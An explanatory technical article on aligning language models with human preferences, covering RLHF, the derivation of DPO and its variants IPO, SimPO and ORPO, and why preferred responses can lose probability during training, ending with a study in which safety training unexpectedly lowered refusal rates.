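# Direct preference alignment of language models and control over their output distribution

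## Language models, preference data and the target distribution

Preference alignment is the stage of training in which developers adjust a language model that can already write fluent text so that it more often gives the answers people prefer. They use a collection of human judgements, usually of the form "this answer is better than that one". The older method uses these judgements to train a separate model that scores answers, then uses reinforcement learning to train the language model to write answers that score higher. Direct alignment algorithms, of which direct preference optimisation (DPO) is the best known, skip both steps and train the language model directly on the judgements.

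Both routes have the same target, a probability distribution over answers that depends on the scores and on the model as it stood before this stage. We can write this distribution down exactly, but reaching it through training is harder, and many of the difficulties with direct alignment arise there.

### How a model assigns a probability to a response

A language model works on tokens, the words and fragments of words into which software cuts a text. Given a prompt x and the tokens written so far, the model outputs a probability for every token in its vocabulary as the next one. The probability of a whole response y is the product of these step-by-step probabilities, as Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*, set out:

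π(y|x) = π(y₁|x) × π(y₂|x, y₁) × … × π(yₘ|x, y₁, …, yₘ₋₁)

The last token of each response is a marker that ends the text, so responses of all lengths belong to one distribution and their probabilities sum to one. Training that raises the probability of one response must therefore lower the probability of others. In reinforcement learning, such a distribution is called a policy, and the policy being trained is written π. It starts as a copy of a fixed reference model, π_ref, and should stay close to it.

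Whole responses have very small probabilities. If each of 100 tokens has a probability of 0.9, the whole response has a probability of about 0.00003. Researchers therefore work with logarithms, which turn the product of token probabilities into a sum (here about −10.5). They compare the policy with its starting point using the log-ratio, log[π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)], which is zero if the response's probability has not changed, positive if it has risen and negative if it has fallen.

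### Preference pairs and the Bradley-Terry model

A preference pair consists of a prompt, two responses to it, and a label for the one a person preferred. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) gives an example from PRISM, a dataset of human feedback on the output of many language models. The models were asked who the president of South Africa is. One answered "Jacob Zuma"; another named Cyril Ramaphosa and warned that its information might be out of date. The annotator preferred the second answer. The label records that preference, but not how strong it was or whether either answer was good.

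To get from such labels to a numerical score, most methods use a model that the statisticians R. A. Bradley and M. E. Terry published in 1952. It assumes that every response has a hidden reward r(x,y), and that the chance of a person preferring one response to another depends only on the difference between their rewards:

P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ(r(x,y₁) − r(x,y₂)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ)

The sigmoid function σ turns any number into a probability. The reward difference is the logarithm of the odds, so equal rewards give a probability of 1/2. A difference of ln 2 (about 0.69) gives odds of two to one in favor of the higher reward, or a probability of 2/3, and a difference of ln 4 gives odds of four to one, or a probability of 0.8.

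The sigmoid can be derived from a model of how people choose. Suppose, as Zeng and colleagues do, that a person perceives each response's reward with an independent random error from the Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve, and picks the response whose reward seems higher. The Bradley-Terry formula then gives the exact probability of each choice. On this reading, an annotator who contradicts herself has a stable ranking but perceives the rewards with random error.

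Pairwise data can identify only differences in reward, as Liu and colleagues note, because adding the same number to the reward of every response to a prompt leaves the predicted choices unchanged. The basic model also assumes a single reward function for everybody, whereas annotators differ in expertise, values and attention. If 84 per cent of annotators choose one response and 16 per cent the other, the formula gives a reward gap of about 1.7, whether the minority made a mistake or sincerely wanted something else. The labels of a single pair cannot distinguish the two cases.

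### Reinforcement learning from human feedback

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the standard method for training a policy from preferences. Its best-documented early use is InstructGPT, a version of OpenAI's GPT-3. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues trained it in three steps with the help of about 40 contractors, as they describe in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022).

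The first step was supervised fine-tuning. Contractors wrote example answers to about 13,000 prompts, and the researchers trained GPT-3 to imitate them. The fine-tuned model served as the reference model for the later steps.

In the second step, the researchers trained an explicit reward model. For each of about 33,000 prompts, a contractor ranked four to nine responses, giving 6 to 36 pairs per prompt. The researchers started with a copy of a fine-tuned language model and replaced its final layer, which outputs token probabilities, with one that outputs a single number, the score. Training minimised −log σ(r(x,y_w) − r(x,y_l)), where y_w is the preferred response in a pair and y_l the other, so that score differences would predict the contractors' choices under the Bradley-Terry model. Because this loss does not fix the zero point of the scores, Ouyang and colleagues then shifted them so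 that example answers written by the contractors averaged zero.

The scores are a usable but imperfect proxy. Contractors agreed with one another on about 73 per cent of comparisons. In a separate test, reward models correctly predicted about 70 per cent of the choices made by contractors who were not in their training data, compared with 72 per cent for contractors who were.

The third step trains the policy. The policy generates a response to a prompt, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm adjusts the policy so that high-scoring responses become more likely. Ouyang and colleagues trained on 31,000 prompts, which needed no human labels, using proximal policy optimisation (PPO), an algorithm that limits how far the policy can move in any one update. Contractors preferred the output of the resulting 1.3-billion-parameter model to that of the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. PPO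 has since become less dominant. In *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) name DPO and group relative policy optimisation, which scores each response against others sampled for the same prompt, as the methods that have become standard.

Reward is only half of what the third step maximises. The full objective is

J(π) = E[r(x,y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

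where E denotes an average over prompts and over responses drawn from the policy. KL(π ‖ π_ref), the KL divergence of the policy from the reference model, is the average log-ratio over the policy's own responses. It is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. (With the two models in the opposite order the average runs over the reference model's responses, and in general the number differs.) The coefficient beta, β, works as a price: each unit of divergence costs beta units of reward. Since the log-ratio of a response is a sum over its tokens, trainers can charge the penalty token by token, as Ouyang and colleagues did. The reward, by contrast, arrives once per response; in *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), an earlier application of the recipe, a single score covered the entire summary.

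The penalty keeps the policy's output similar to the text the reward model has seen, because the reward model is accurate only on such text. A policy that maximises the score alone soon produces text unlike it. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) contains samples from models trained, without the penalty, to raise a mock sentiment score. Two continuations of the same sentence about love both begin "! These These These sound flowed instantly". The policies nevertheless reached a mean score of around +8, and a bonus for randomness did not restore sensible text.

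The penalty would still be needed with a better reward model. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, point out that a policy trained only to maximize expected reward would do best by putting all its probability on the single highest-scoring text, even if the scores captured human preferences perfectly. The model could then produce only one answer, which few people would want.

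### The distribution that maximises the objective

With the penalty in place, the best policy is a spread of responses, and its exact form follows from a short argument. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give it in full. Take one prompt, and put the reward and the penalty under a single average:

J(π) = E[r(x,y) − β log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x))]

Since r equals β times the logarithm of exp(r/β), the two terms merge:

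J(π) = −β · E[log(π(y|x) / (π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x,y)/β)))]

This looks like a KL divergence between the policy and the expression π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x,y)/β). The expression is never negative, but it is not yet a probability distribution, because over all responses it sums to some number other than one. Call that number the normalising constant:

Z(x) = Σ π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x,y)/β), summed over every possible response y

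Division by Z(x) produces a proper distribution,

π∗(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x,y)/β) / Z(x)

and the objective becomes

J(π) = β log Z(x) − β · KL(π ‖ π∗)

The first term does not depend on the policy. The second is optimal when the KL divergence is zero, which happens only when the two distributions are the same. So the optimal policy is the target distribution π∗, which is the reference model's distribution with each probability multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially with reward, then rescaled so that the probabilities sum to one.

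Korbak and colleagues read the formula as Bayes' rule, with the reference model as the prior, the exponentiated reward as the evidence, and the target as the posterior. They use this reading to separate choosing a target from approximating it, and either step can fail. The rewards may misrepresent what people want, in which case a policy that matches the target perfectly is still a bad one. Or the target may be sound and the policy may miss it, either because training is imperfect or because no setting of the network's parameters reproduces the target. The derivation above does not account for this last problem, because it lets π be any distribution, including ones the network cannot represent.

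Z(x) is also hard to compute, because it is a sum over every text the model could write. With a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, the size that Zeng and colleagues report for Meta's Llama 3, there are more than 10⁵¹⁰ different texts of exactly 100 tokens, and each needs a probability from the reference model and a score from the reward model. Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2024) call this enumeration impractical in *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization*, and Rafailov and colleagues note that even estimating Z(x) takes a lot of computation. Z(x) also differs for each prompt, so it would have to be computed separately for each one.

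Reinforcement learning does not require computing the constant Z(x), because a term that is the same for every policy does not affect which policy is best. DPO does not require it either, because Z(x) cancels in the comparison of two responses to the same prompt. But calculating the target probability of a particular response does require Z(x), or a good estimate of it.

### A worked example with four responses

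Suppose that a prompt has only four possible responses, A, B, C and D, and that beta is 1. The sum is then easy.

| Response | Reference probability | Reward | exp(reward) | Product | Target, beta = 1 | Target, beta = ½ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.4 | 0 | 1 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.077 |
| B | 0.3 | ln 2 | 2 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.231 |
| C | 0.2 | ln 4 | 4 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.615 |
| D | 0.1 | ln 2 | 2 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.077 |

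The products sum to 2, so Z = 2, and halving each product gives the target probabilities for β = 1. C's probability doubles and A's halves. B and D keep the same probability, although both have a positive reward and each beats A two times out of three under the Bradley-Terry model. A response gains probability only if its factor exp(r/β) exceeds Z, or equivalently if its reward exceeds β ln Z. For β = 1 this threshold is ln 2, which is the reward of B and D.

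The sign of a reward has no significance in itself. Adding ln 2 to all four rewards doubles every product, raises Z to 4 and the threshold to ln 4, and leaves the targets unchanged. Rafailov and colleagues prove that, in general, adding a constant to all the rewards for one prompt changes neither the predicted preferences nor the optimal policy. A high probability in the target distribution also doesn't imply a high reward. B and D have equal rewards, so a person would be equally likely to choose either, but B's target is three times D's because B was already three times as probable under the reference model.

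The target scores higher on the objective than the obvious alternatives. A policy that keeps the reference probabilities has an average reward of 0.555 and no penalty. A policy that always answers with C has an average reward of 1.386, the highest possible, but its divergence from the reference model is 1.609, which leaves a net of −0.223. The target has an average reward of 0.832 and a penalty of 0.139, for a net of 0.693, which equals β ln Z, as the last form of the objective requires.

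Halving β to 0.5 halves the penalty on divergence and squares every factor in the formula, so 1, 2, 4 and 2 become 1, 4, 16 and 4. Z rises to 5.2, and C's target rises from 0.4 to about 0.615. B's target falls from 0.3 to 0.231, even though its reward is unchanged, because the threshold β ln Z rises from 0.693 to 0.824. Raising β from 1 to 2 instead lowers the threshold to 0.623 and increases B's target slightly, to 0.311. As β becomes very large, the threshold approaches 0.555, the average reward under the reference model, and the targets approach the reference probabilities. As β approaches zero, the threshold approaches C's reward and C takes nearly all the probability.

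## How DPO fits a policy without a reward model

The formula for the target distribution gives the best policy for a reward function. Direct preference optimisation inverts this formula. The best policy's probabilities, relative to those of the reference model, determine the reward up to a constant, so a trainer can fit a reward to people's choices by adjusting the language model itself.

### From the target distribution to the loss

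The derivation that Rafailov and colleagues give starts with the logarithm of the target distribution, solved for the reward:

r(x,y) = β log[π∗(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)] + β log Z(x)

The first term is beta times the log-ratio, which is easy to compute. The second contains the normalising constant, which is not. But Z(x) depends only on the prompt, and the Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between the rewards of two responses to the same prompt. In that difference β log Z(x) appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, and cancels:

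P(y_w preferred to y_l) = σ(β log[π∗(y_w|x)/π_ref(y_w|x)] − β log[π∗(y_l|x)/π_ref(y_l|x)])

This expresses the probability of a human choice in terms of two language models. Nobody has π∗, so the trainer puts the policy π in its place and looks for the parameters that make the recorded labels as probable as possible. That means minimising

L_DPO = −E[log σ(r̂(x,y_w) − r̂(x,y_l))], where r̂(x,y) = β log[π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)]

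and the average runs over the preference pairs in the dataset. The quantity r̂ is the implicit reward, and the difference between the two implicit rewards is the margin. The loss is the one Ouyang and colleagues used for their reward model, with the implicit reward in place of the reward model's score.

Rafailov and colleagues prove that log-ratios can express the same preferences as any reward function, even though the policy's probabilities must sum to one and a reward model's output is unconstrained. As long as the reference model gives every response some probability, subtracting β log Z(x) from any reward function gives the only implicit reward that predicts the same choices. In the four-response example with β = 1, this turns the rewards 0, ln 2, ln 4 and ln 2 into −ln 2, 0, ln 2 and 0, which are the log-ratios of the target distribution.

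Each preference pair requires four log-probabilities, one for each of the two responses under the policy and the reference model, and the loss fits in about a dozen lines of code. The policy generates no text during training. The loss has no separate KL penalty, which, as *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* points out, enters only through the reference model. Rafailov and colleagues set β to 0.1 by default and to 0.5 for summarisation. Ideally, the responses in the dataset come from the reference model. When they came from another model that was unavailable, Rafailov and colleagues first fine-tuned a model on the preferred responses and used it as the reference to reduce the mismatch.

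### What one training step does

The gradient of the loss shows how a pair changes the policy:

∇L_DPO = −β E[σ(r̂(x,y_l) − r̂(x,y_w)) × (∇log π(y_w|x) − ∇log π(y_l|x))]

Training moves the parameters against the gradient, so the bracket on the right pushes the preferred response's log-probability up and the rejected response's down. However, the loss constrains only the difference between them, and in a real network both can fall. The sigmoid in front is a weight equal to the probability of the wrong choice under the current implicit rewards. It is close to 1 when the rejected response has a much higher implicit reward than the preferred one, and close to 0 when the reverse is true, so training concentrates on the pairs the model has not yet fitted. Rafailov and colleagues found that without this weight the model could degenerate.

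For the pair "C over A" in the four-response example, with β = 1, the policy equals the reference model before training, so both implicit rewards are zero. The predicted probability that a person prefers C is 1/2, the loss is ln 2, or 0.693, and the weight is 1/2. At the target, C has gone from 0.2 to 0.4 and A from 0.4 to 0.2. Their implicit rewards are ln 2 and −ln 2, so the margin is ln 4 and the predicted probability is 0.8, as it should be. The loss has fallen to −ln 0.8, or 0.223. With β = ½, the loss at the target would be the same, because the gap between the two log-ratios would be twice as large and multiplying by β would halve it.

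At the target, a "C over A" label still has a weight of 0.2, so another one would push the two responses further apart. The policy stays in place because some labels favor A. Under the Bradley-Terry model, one person in five chooses A. Four labels for C push with a weight of 0.2 each and the single label for A pushes back with a weight of 0.8, so the pushes cancel. The average loss over the five labels is 0.500, the lowest possible for any margin.

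### When DPO and reward modelling share an optimum

Rafailov and colleagues show that DPO and RLHF have the same optimal policy if the Bradley-Terry model describes people's choices correctly and the reward model has reached its own optimum. Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, prove that the two optima coincide even when the Bradley-Terry model is wrong, provided that some finite reward function minimises the reward model's loss. They coincide because both methods minimise the same loss and differ only in how they write the reward. For example, if most people prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, no reward function can reproduce the cycle, but both methods reach the same compromise. The shared optimum reflects what people want only if the preference model is correct.

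The other two conditions are harder to meet. The proofs allow the policy to be any probability distribution and the reward to be any function, but a real network can represent only some of these. A reward model may easily represent a score that corresponds to a policy the language model cannot represent, or the reverse. The proofs also assume an average over all the pairs and labels that could be drawn, with every response appearing in some pair. A real dataset contains a tiny fraction of these, and how a network treats the rest depends on how it generalises.

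Two training procedures with the same optimum may not get equally close to it. Rafailov and colleagues tested this on a task where the true reward was known. They trained GPT-2-large to continue film reviews in a positive tone, with a sentiment classifier as the reward, and plotted reward against KL divergence from the reference model over 22 training runs. DPO obtained more reward than PPO at every level of divergence, even when PPO used the classifier's own scores. On summaries of Reddit posts, GPT-4 rated DPO's output above human-written summaries about 61 per cent of the time, compared with 57 per cent for PPO at its best. The largest of these models had 6 billion parameters, so the results are evidence of little more than that DPO optimises well at that scale.

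### Labels that never disagree

The balance between C and A depended on one person in five choosing A. If everyone in the dataset chooses C, no comparison penalizes a larger margin. The loss −log σ(margin) keeps falling as the margin grows, from 0.0067 at a margin of 5 to 0.00005 at a margin of 10, but never reaches zero. The best fit is therefore an infinite margin, which requires the policy to give A zero probability. A larger beta multiplies the gap between the log-ratios, which slows the gap's growth but doesn't limit it. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues conclude that the KL penalty weakens as preferences become more one-sided.

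Labels can be unanimous even when people disagree. If people prefer C 80 per cent of the time and three of them label the pair, there is a 51 per cent chance that all three choose C. A pair with only one label is always unanimous. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues tested DPO on a toy problem with three possible responses, where each pair was labelled once and the labels formed a consistent ranking. In ten runs of 18,000 training steps each, DPO converged on always giving the top response, whatever the value of beta. In a language model, pairs share parameters, so labels on similar pairs can push the policy in opposite directions, and trainers can stop training before the policy converges.

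The reward model in RLHF has the same infinite optimum when labels are unanimous. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues argue that this causes less harm in RLHF because in practice researchers regularise reward models and leave them underfitted. The reward gaps therefore stay finite, and the KL penalty in the next step can still keep the policy close to the reference model. DPO lacks this protection because it has no separate reward model.

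### IPO and the finite margin

Their remedy, identity preference optimisation (IPO), replaces the Bradley-Terry reward in the training objective with the probability that a response beats another drawn at random from the distribution that produced the dataset. This probability cannot exceed 1, so the penalty is always weighed against a finite reward. The earlier derivation of the target distribution still applies, with the win probability as the reward. At the optimum, the gap between two responses' log-ratios equals the difference between their win probabilities divided by β, so it is never more than 1/β.

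To get from there to a loss for individual labels, let h be the log-ratio of the preferred response minus that of the rejected one. Each pair counts twice, once in the order "preferred, rejected" with 1/β as the goal for the gap, and once in reverse order with a goal of zero. The sum of the two squared errors is smallest halfway between, which gives

L_IPO = E[(h − 1/(2β))²]

DPO's loss keeps falling as the gap h grows, whereas IPO's loss starts to rise again once h exceeds 1/(2β). Suppose a reference model gives two responses a probability of 1/2 each and everyone prefers the first. DPO's optimum gives the first response a probability of 1 for every β. IPO's optimum gives it 0.62 for β = 1 and 0.99 for β = 0.1, so β again controls the distance from the reference model.

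IPO does not in general aim at the distribution that the Bradley-Terry rewards define. In the four-response example, if the dataset comes from the reference model, C beats a random response 68.7 per cent of the time and A does so 37.3 per cent of the time. With β = 1, IPO's optimum gives C a probability of 0.239 and A a probability of 0.350, whereas the distribution defined by the rewards gives them 0.4 and 0.2. A smaller β would move the policy further from the reference model, but in general it would still not produce that distribution.

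*Margin Adaptive DPO* (2025) raises a related objection, that IPO's loss sets the same target for every pair, a margin of 1/2 once h is multiplied by beta. Training therefore exaggerates true reward gaps smaller than that and suppresses larger ones. When each pair has a single label, the loss treats a barely better answer the same as a vastly better one.

### SimPO and ORPO

Simple preference optimisation (SimPO) drops the reference model. Meng, Xia and Chen (2024), in *SimPO*, object that DPO trains the ratio of the policy's probabilities to the reference model's, although only the policy generates text. A policy can therefore give the preferred response the higher implicit reward and still be more likely to write the rejected one. In their DPO-trained models, the preferred response had the higher average log-probability per token in only about half of the training pairs. This is not necessarily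 a failure of training, because in the four-response example even the exact target makes A twice as likely as D, although D has the higher reward.

SimPO instead scores a response by its own average log-probability per token:

L_SimPO = −E[log σ((β/|y_w|) log π(y_w|x) − (β/|y_l|) log π(y_l|x) − γ)]

where |y| is the number of tokens in the response. The division corrects for length. If every token has a probability of 0.9, the log-probability of a 200-token response is twice as far below zero as that of a 100-token one, but both average −0.105. Without the correction, Meng and colleagues found that the model drifted towards longer and worse text.

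The constant γ, which was set between 0.5 and 1.5, is added to the rejected response's score before the two scores are compared. The loss is ln 2 when the chosen response leads by exactly γ, and it keeps falling as the gap widens, whereas IPO's loss is lowest when the gap equals its margin. Beta also has a different meaning here, since it only scales the scores, and values of 2.0 to 2.5 worked well.

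Omitting the reference model, as SimPO does, saves 70 to 140 gigabytes of memory for a policy with 70 billion parameters, according to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026). The guide also warns that the policy has more freedom to drift or collapse. Meng and colleagues report that the divergence stayed low in their experiments, and credit a small learning rate and varied data. No term in the loss keeps the divergence low, so this result may not hold in other training runs. Without a reference model in the loss, SimPO also has no connection to the target distribution π∗.

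Odds ratio preference optimisation (ORPO) goes a step further and merges preference training with supervised fine-tuning. The motivation came from an experiment by Hong, Lee and Thorne (2024), in *ORPO*. They fine-tuned a model with 350 million parameters on preferred responses only, and the log-probability of the rejected responses rose as well, because fine-tuning contains no penalty for them. ORPO adds one:

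L_ORPO = E[−log P(y_w|x) − λ log σ(log odds(y_w|x) − log odds(y_l|x))]

Here P is the exponential of the average log-probability per token, and the odds are P/(1 − P). The first term is ordinary fine-tuning on the preferred response, and λ weights the second. If P is 0.9 for the preferred response and 0.8 for the rejected one, the odds are 9 and 4, their ratio is 2.25, and the second term is 0.368 before it is multiplied by λ. Hong and colleagues used values of λ between 0.1 and 0.25 for their larger models. They needed neither a reference model nor a separate fine-tuning stage.

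ORPO's single stage is a weakness. Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2026), in *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur*, trained Llama 3.1 8B with one-stage and two-stage versions of ORPO and tested the results on AlpacaEval 2. In this benchmark GPT-4 Turbo compares a model's answers to 805 questions with reference answers, and the score is the percentage of comparisons the model wins, corrected for length. One-stage ORPO scored 14.8 per cent. Fine-tuning first and then training on the odds-ratio term alone raised this to 24.1 per cent, about level with DPO's 23.4. Keeping the fine-tuning term in the second stage lowered the score to 13.4, so a separate first stage was not enough by itself. Gorbatovski and colleagues had expected the fine-tuning term to be redundant there, because the odds-ratio term already contains the log-probability of the preferred response.

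### How much the choice of loss matters

Meng and colleagues reported that SimPO beat DPO by up to 6.4 points on AlpacaEval 2 and 7.5 on Arena-Hard, a set of 500 harder technical questions. Much of this advantage disappears when the methods are tuned equally. Gorbatovski and colleagues gave every method a fine-tuned starting model and tried at least six values of beta and four learning rates for each. On summarisation with a 3-billion-parameter model, DPO, IPO, SimPO and ORPO won between 90.2 and 91.6 per cent of comparisons. On Arena-Hard with Llama 3.1 8B, they scored between 19.0 and 21.5 per cent, with margins of error of about two points.

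IPO's results depend heavily on the set-up. In Meng and colleagues' comparison, a Mistral model with 7 billion parameters scored 11.8 per cent on AlpacaEval 2 after IPO and 15.1 after DPO. In Gorbatovski and colleagues' experiments with a Mistral model of the same size and the same two datasets, IPO had the highest length-corrected score of all the methods. Benchmark scores alone give little reason to prefer one of these losses, and tuning beta and the learning rate would probably improve scores more than changing the loss.

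DPO remains the usual starting point in post-training, the stage after a model's initial training on large amounts of text. Lanchantin and colleagues named it in 2025 as one of the two standard methods. Recent work uses its variants mainly as components of more specialised research methods. *MDPO* (2025), a method for mathematical reasoning, builds on SimPO and calls it one of the most popular preference optimisation methods. *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (2025) uses IPO's loss for safety training, on the grounds that DPO's unbounded implicit reward can overwhelm the KL penalty.

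## Why the probability of preferred responses can fall

DPO's loss constrains only the margin between two responses, so the preferred response can become less probable during training, and in practice it often does. *Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) calls this likelihood displacement. The average log-probability of the preferred responses falls as the loss falls.

### A ratio without a level

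Take the four-response example again, with β = 1, and suppose that annotators compare only C and A, and 80 per cent prefer C. The best margin is ln 4. The reference model makes A twice as likely as C, so this margin requires the policy to make C twice as likely as A. Any policy with π(C) = 2π(A) minimises the loss, including both of these:

| | Reference model | Target | Another minimiser |
|---|---|---|---|
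| A | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.01 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.30 |
| C | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.02 |
| D | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.67 |
| DPO loss on C against A | 0.693 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| Reward minus KL penalty | 0.555 | 0.693 | −0.491 |

In the last column, C has lost nine-tenths of its probability, and D, which no annotator compared with anything, has two-thirds of the total. This policy scores far below the reference model on the RLHF objective, yet it has the same DPO loss as the target. Labels that linked all four responses would determine three ratios and, because the probabilities sum to one, every probability. But most preference datasets contain only one pair per prompt.

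The DPO loss does not change if the probabilities of the preferred and rejected responses shrink by the same factor. Guo, Li and Chen (2025) call this likelihood underdetermination in *Proximalized Preference Optimization for Diverse Feedback Types*. In *AlphaPO*, Gupta, Tang and colleagues (2025) cite an extreme case from Fisch and colleagues, who pointed out that DPO's optima include policies that give almost no probability to any preferred response in the training data.

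The fall can be very large. In *On the Sparsity of Direct Preference Optimization* (2026), GPT-2 Medium was trained on 100 pairs for 1,000 epochs (passes through the data). The average log-probability of the preferred responses fell from −247.2 to −308.3, and that of the rejected responses fell from −258.9 to −436.9. The gap grew from 11.7 to 128.6, as the loss requires, yet a typical preferred response became about 10²⁶ times less likely. Few people would train for so many epochs, but the same pattern appears in ordinary runs. In *ACPO* (2026), which studies image-and-text models, the implicit reward of preferred responses rose briefly under DPO and then declined.

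### Why both probabilities move together

Underdetermination allows the probability of a preferred response to fall but does not cause it to fall. Suppose the policy had a separate adjustable score for each of the four responses. Training on C against A would raise C's score, lower A's by the same amount and leave the other two unchanged. Starting from the reference model, the policy would end with probabilities of 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.1, which is exactly the target in this example. C's probability would rise throughout training.

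A language model has no such separate scores. All responses share the same parameters, so pushing one down also moves others. Let g_w and g_l be the gradients of the log-probabilities of the preferred and rejected responses, that is, the directions in parameter space that raise each one fastest. A small training step on one pair moves the parameters along g_w − g_l, and the preferred response's log-probability changes in proportion to

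‖g_w‖² − g_w · g_l

The first term directly raises the probability of the preferred response. The second is a side effect of lowering the probability of the rejected response, and it grows with the overlap between the two gradients. If the overlap exceeds ‖g_w‖², the probability of the preferred response falls. Gupta and colleagues prove a more general form of this condition. The margin still grows, in proportion to ‖g_w − g_l‖². For example, if the model has one parameter, with g_w = 1 and g_l = 3, the preferred response changes by −2 units, the rejected one by −6, and the margin by +4.

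Preference pairs also affect one another during training. In *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025), one training step on a single pair raised the probability of the preferred response, lowered that of the rejected one, and barely changed that of unrelated text. It also raised the probability of responses similar in meaning to the preferred one. In a large dataset, this spillover from one pair can counteract the update from another, which the paper suggests as a possible cause of displacement.

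Guo and colleagues add a reason why the loss doesn't reverse the fall in probability. After the earlier stages of training, both responses in a pair are far more probable than meaningless text, so disturbing the parameters tends to lower both probabilities. Once the margin is large, the weight on the pair is close to zero, and the loss does almost nothing to raise either probability again.

### Where the lost probability goes

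Razin and colleagues analysed the last step of a language model's computation to find out which responses gain probability. The model turns the prompt and the tokens so far into a list of numbers called the hidden vector h. Each token z in the vocabulary has its own vector W_z, and the token's score is the inner product of W_z and h. The softmax function exponentiates the scores and rescales them into probabilities.

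When each response is a single token, the difference between the two log-probabilities equals the difference between the two scores, (W_w − W_l) · h, where h is the hidden state and W_w and W_l are the output vectors of the preferred and rejected tokens. Training therefore moves h in the direction W_w − W_l, which raises or lowers every other token's score according to how well that token's vector aligns with this direction. If the preferred and rejected tokens have similar vectors, what they have in common cancels, and the remaining direction may have little to do with the meaning of the preferred token.

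An invented example shows how this can reverse a model's answer. Suppose the vocabulary is "Yes" with the vector (1, 0), "No" with (−1, 0) and "Never" with (−2, 2), and h starts at (−1.5, −1.5). The probabilities are then 0.04, 0.79 and 0.18. Training the model to prefer "No" to "Never" moves h along (1, −2). Adding that vector once lowers "Never" to 0.001, as intended, but it also lowers "No" to 0.73 and raises "Yes" to 0.27. Adding it a second time makes "Yes" the most likely answer, at 0.73. Because "Never" is a stronger negative than "No", moving h away from "Never" also moves it away from negation.

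The example keeps the token vectors fixed, but training a real model also changes them. That change raises the preferred token's probability, which therefore falls only when the movement of h lowers it by more. Razin and colleagues also prove that if h stays fixed and only the token vectors change, the preferred token's probability never falls. They use this result to argue against Ren and Sutherland, who attributed displacement to a "squeezing effect", in which pushing down an unlikely response moves its probability to tokens that are already likely. In the simple model where Ren and Sutherland derived the effect, the upward push on the preferred token always cancels it. *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) nevertheless lists squeezing as a separate training failure in which probability concentrates on a few high-confidence outputs while both labelled responses become less likely.

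Real models behaved much like the invented one. Razin and colleagues used DPO to train OLMo-1B, Gemma-2B and Llama-3-8B on a single prompt, which asked whether the model agreed with a statement. The preferred and dispreferred answers were one token each. Training OLMo-1B to prefer "No" over "Never" lowered the probability of "No" from 0.85 to as low as 0.01, and "Yes" was among the tokens that gained most. Training Llama-3-8B to prefer "Sure" over "Yes" lowered the probability of "Sure" from 0.98 to 0.39, while "Maybe", "No" and "Never" gained. These runs used one prompt, one token per answer and models with up to 8 billion parameters, so displacement does not require long responses, conflicting examples or a lack of capacity. It also occurred with IPO's loss and in models without prior supervised fine-tuning.

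But the reversals of meaning were often temporary. The figures above are the largest drops between any two steps of a run. In OLMo-1B, "Yes" had gained 0.40 on average after five steps, but by step 25 a lower-case "no" had gained 0.90. In Gemma-2B, "No" dipped along the way but was about 0.84 higher after 100 steps than at the start.

### The CHES score

For responses of many tokens, the result also depends on the hidden vectors at every position. Razin and colleagues condense this into the centered hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score. Let H_w be the sum of the hidden vectors over all positions in the preferred response, and H_l the same sum for the rejected one:

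CHES = H_w · H_l − ‖H_w‖²

This score has the same form as the gradient condition above, but with the opposite sign and with sums of hidden vectors in place of gradients. A high score predicts that the preferred response's probability will fall. The score is zero if the two sums are identical, strongly negative if they are unrelated, and positive if H_l extends further than H_w in the same direction. The full formula gives each pair of positions its own coefficient. Razin and colleagues found that these coefficients were mostly positive in the models they tested, and set them all to one.

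To test the score, they ranked the pairs in a dataset by it, took sets of 512 from five points in the ranking and trained a separate model on each. On UltraFeedback, a standard preference dataset, the order of the sets by score matched their order by displacement perfectly in every model. Pairs with high scores sharply reduced the probability of the preferred responses, while pairs with low scores raised it. Edit distance, the number of changes needed to turn one text into the other, did not predict displacement, although earlier work had proposed it as the cause.

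The score tends to be high when the rejected response is the longer one, because nearly all hidden vectors in current models point in broadly similar directions, so a longer response has a larger sum. Razin and colleagues filtered data with a version that divides by the response lengths. Both versions can be computed before training, with one pass of the model over the dataset. But the theory behind the score describes a single instant of training and gives no general way to predict which long responses will become more likely.

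### An experiment on refusing unsafe prompts

Razin and colleagues' most serious result concerns safety training. They tried to make Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which already refused most harmful requests, refuse more often. The prompts came from SORRY-Bench, a collection of 450 unsafe requests. Each model wrote two responses to every prompt, and a judge model labelled each response as a refusal or not. Refusals were preferred over non-refusals, and a reward model chose between responses with the same label.

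After one epoch of DPO, Gemma's refusal rate on the training prompts fell from 80.5 to 54.8 per cent and Llama's from 74.4 to 33.4 per cent, with similar drops on held-out prompts. Refusal rates fell even though the training had no goal that competed with refusal. For more than 70 per cent of the prompts, both responses were refusals, so most labels trained the model to prefer one refusal to another, much like the earlier example of preferring "No" to "Never". Lowering the probability of the rejected refusal also lowered that of the preferred one, and answers that complied with the request became more probable.

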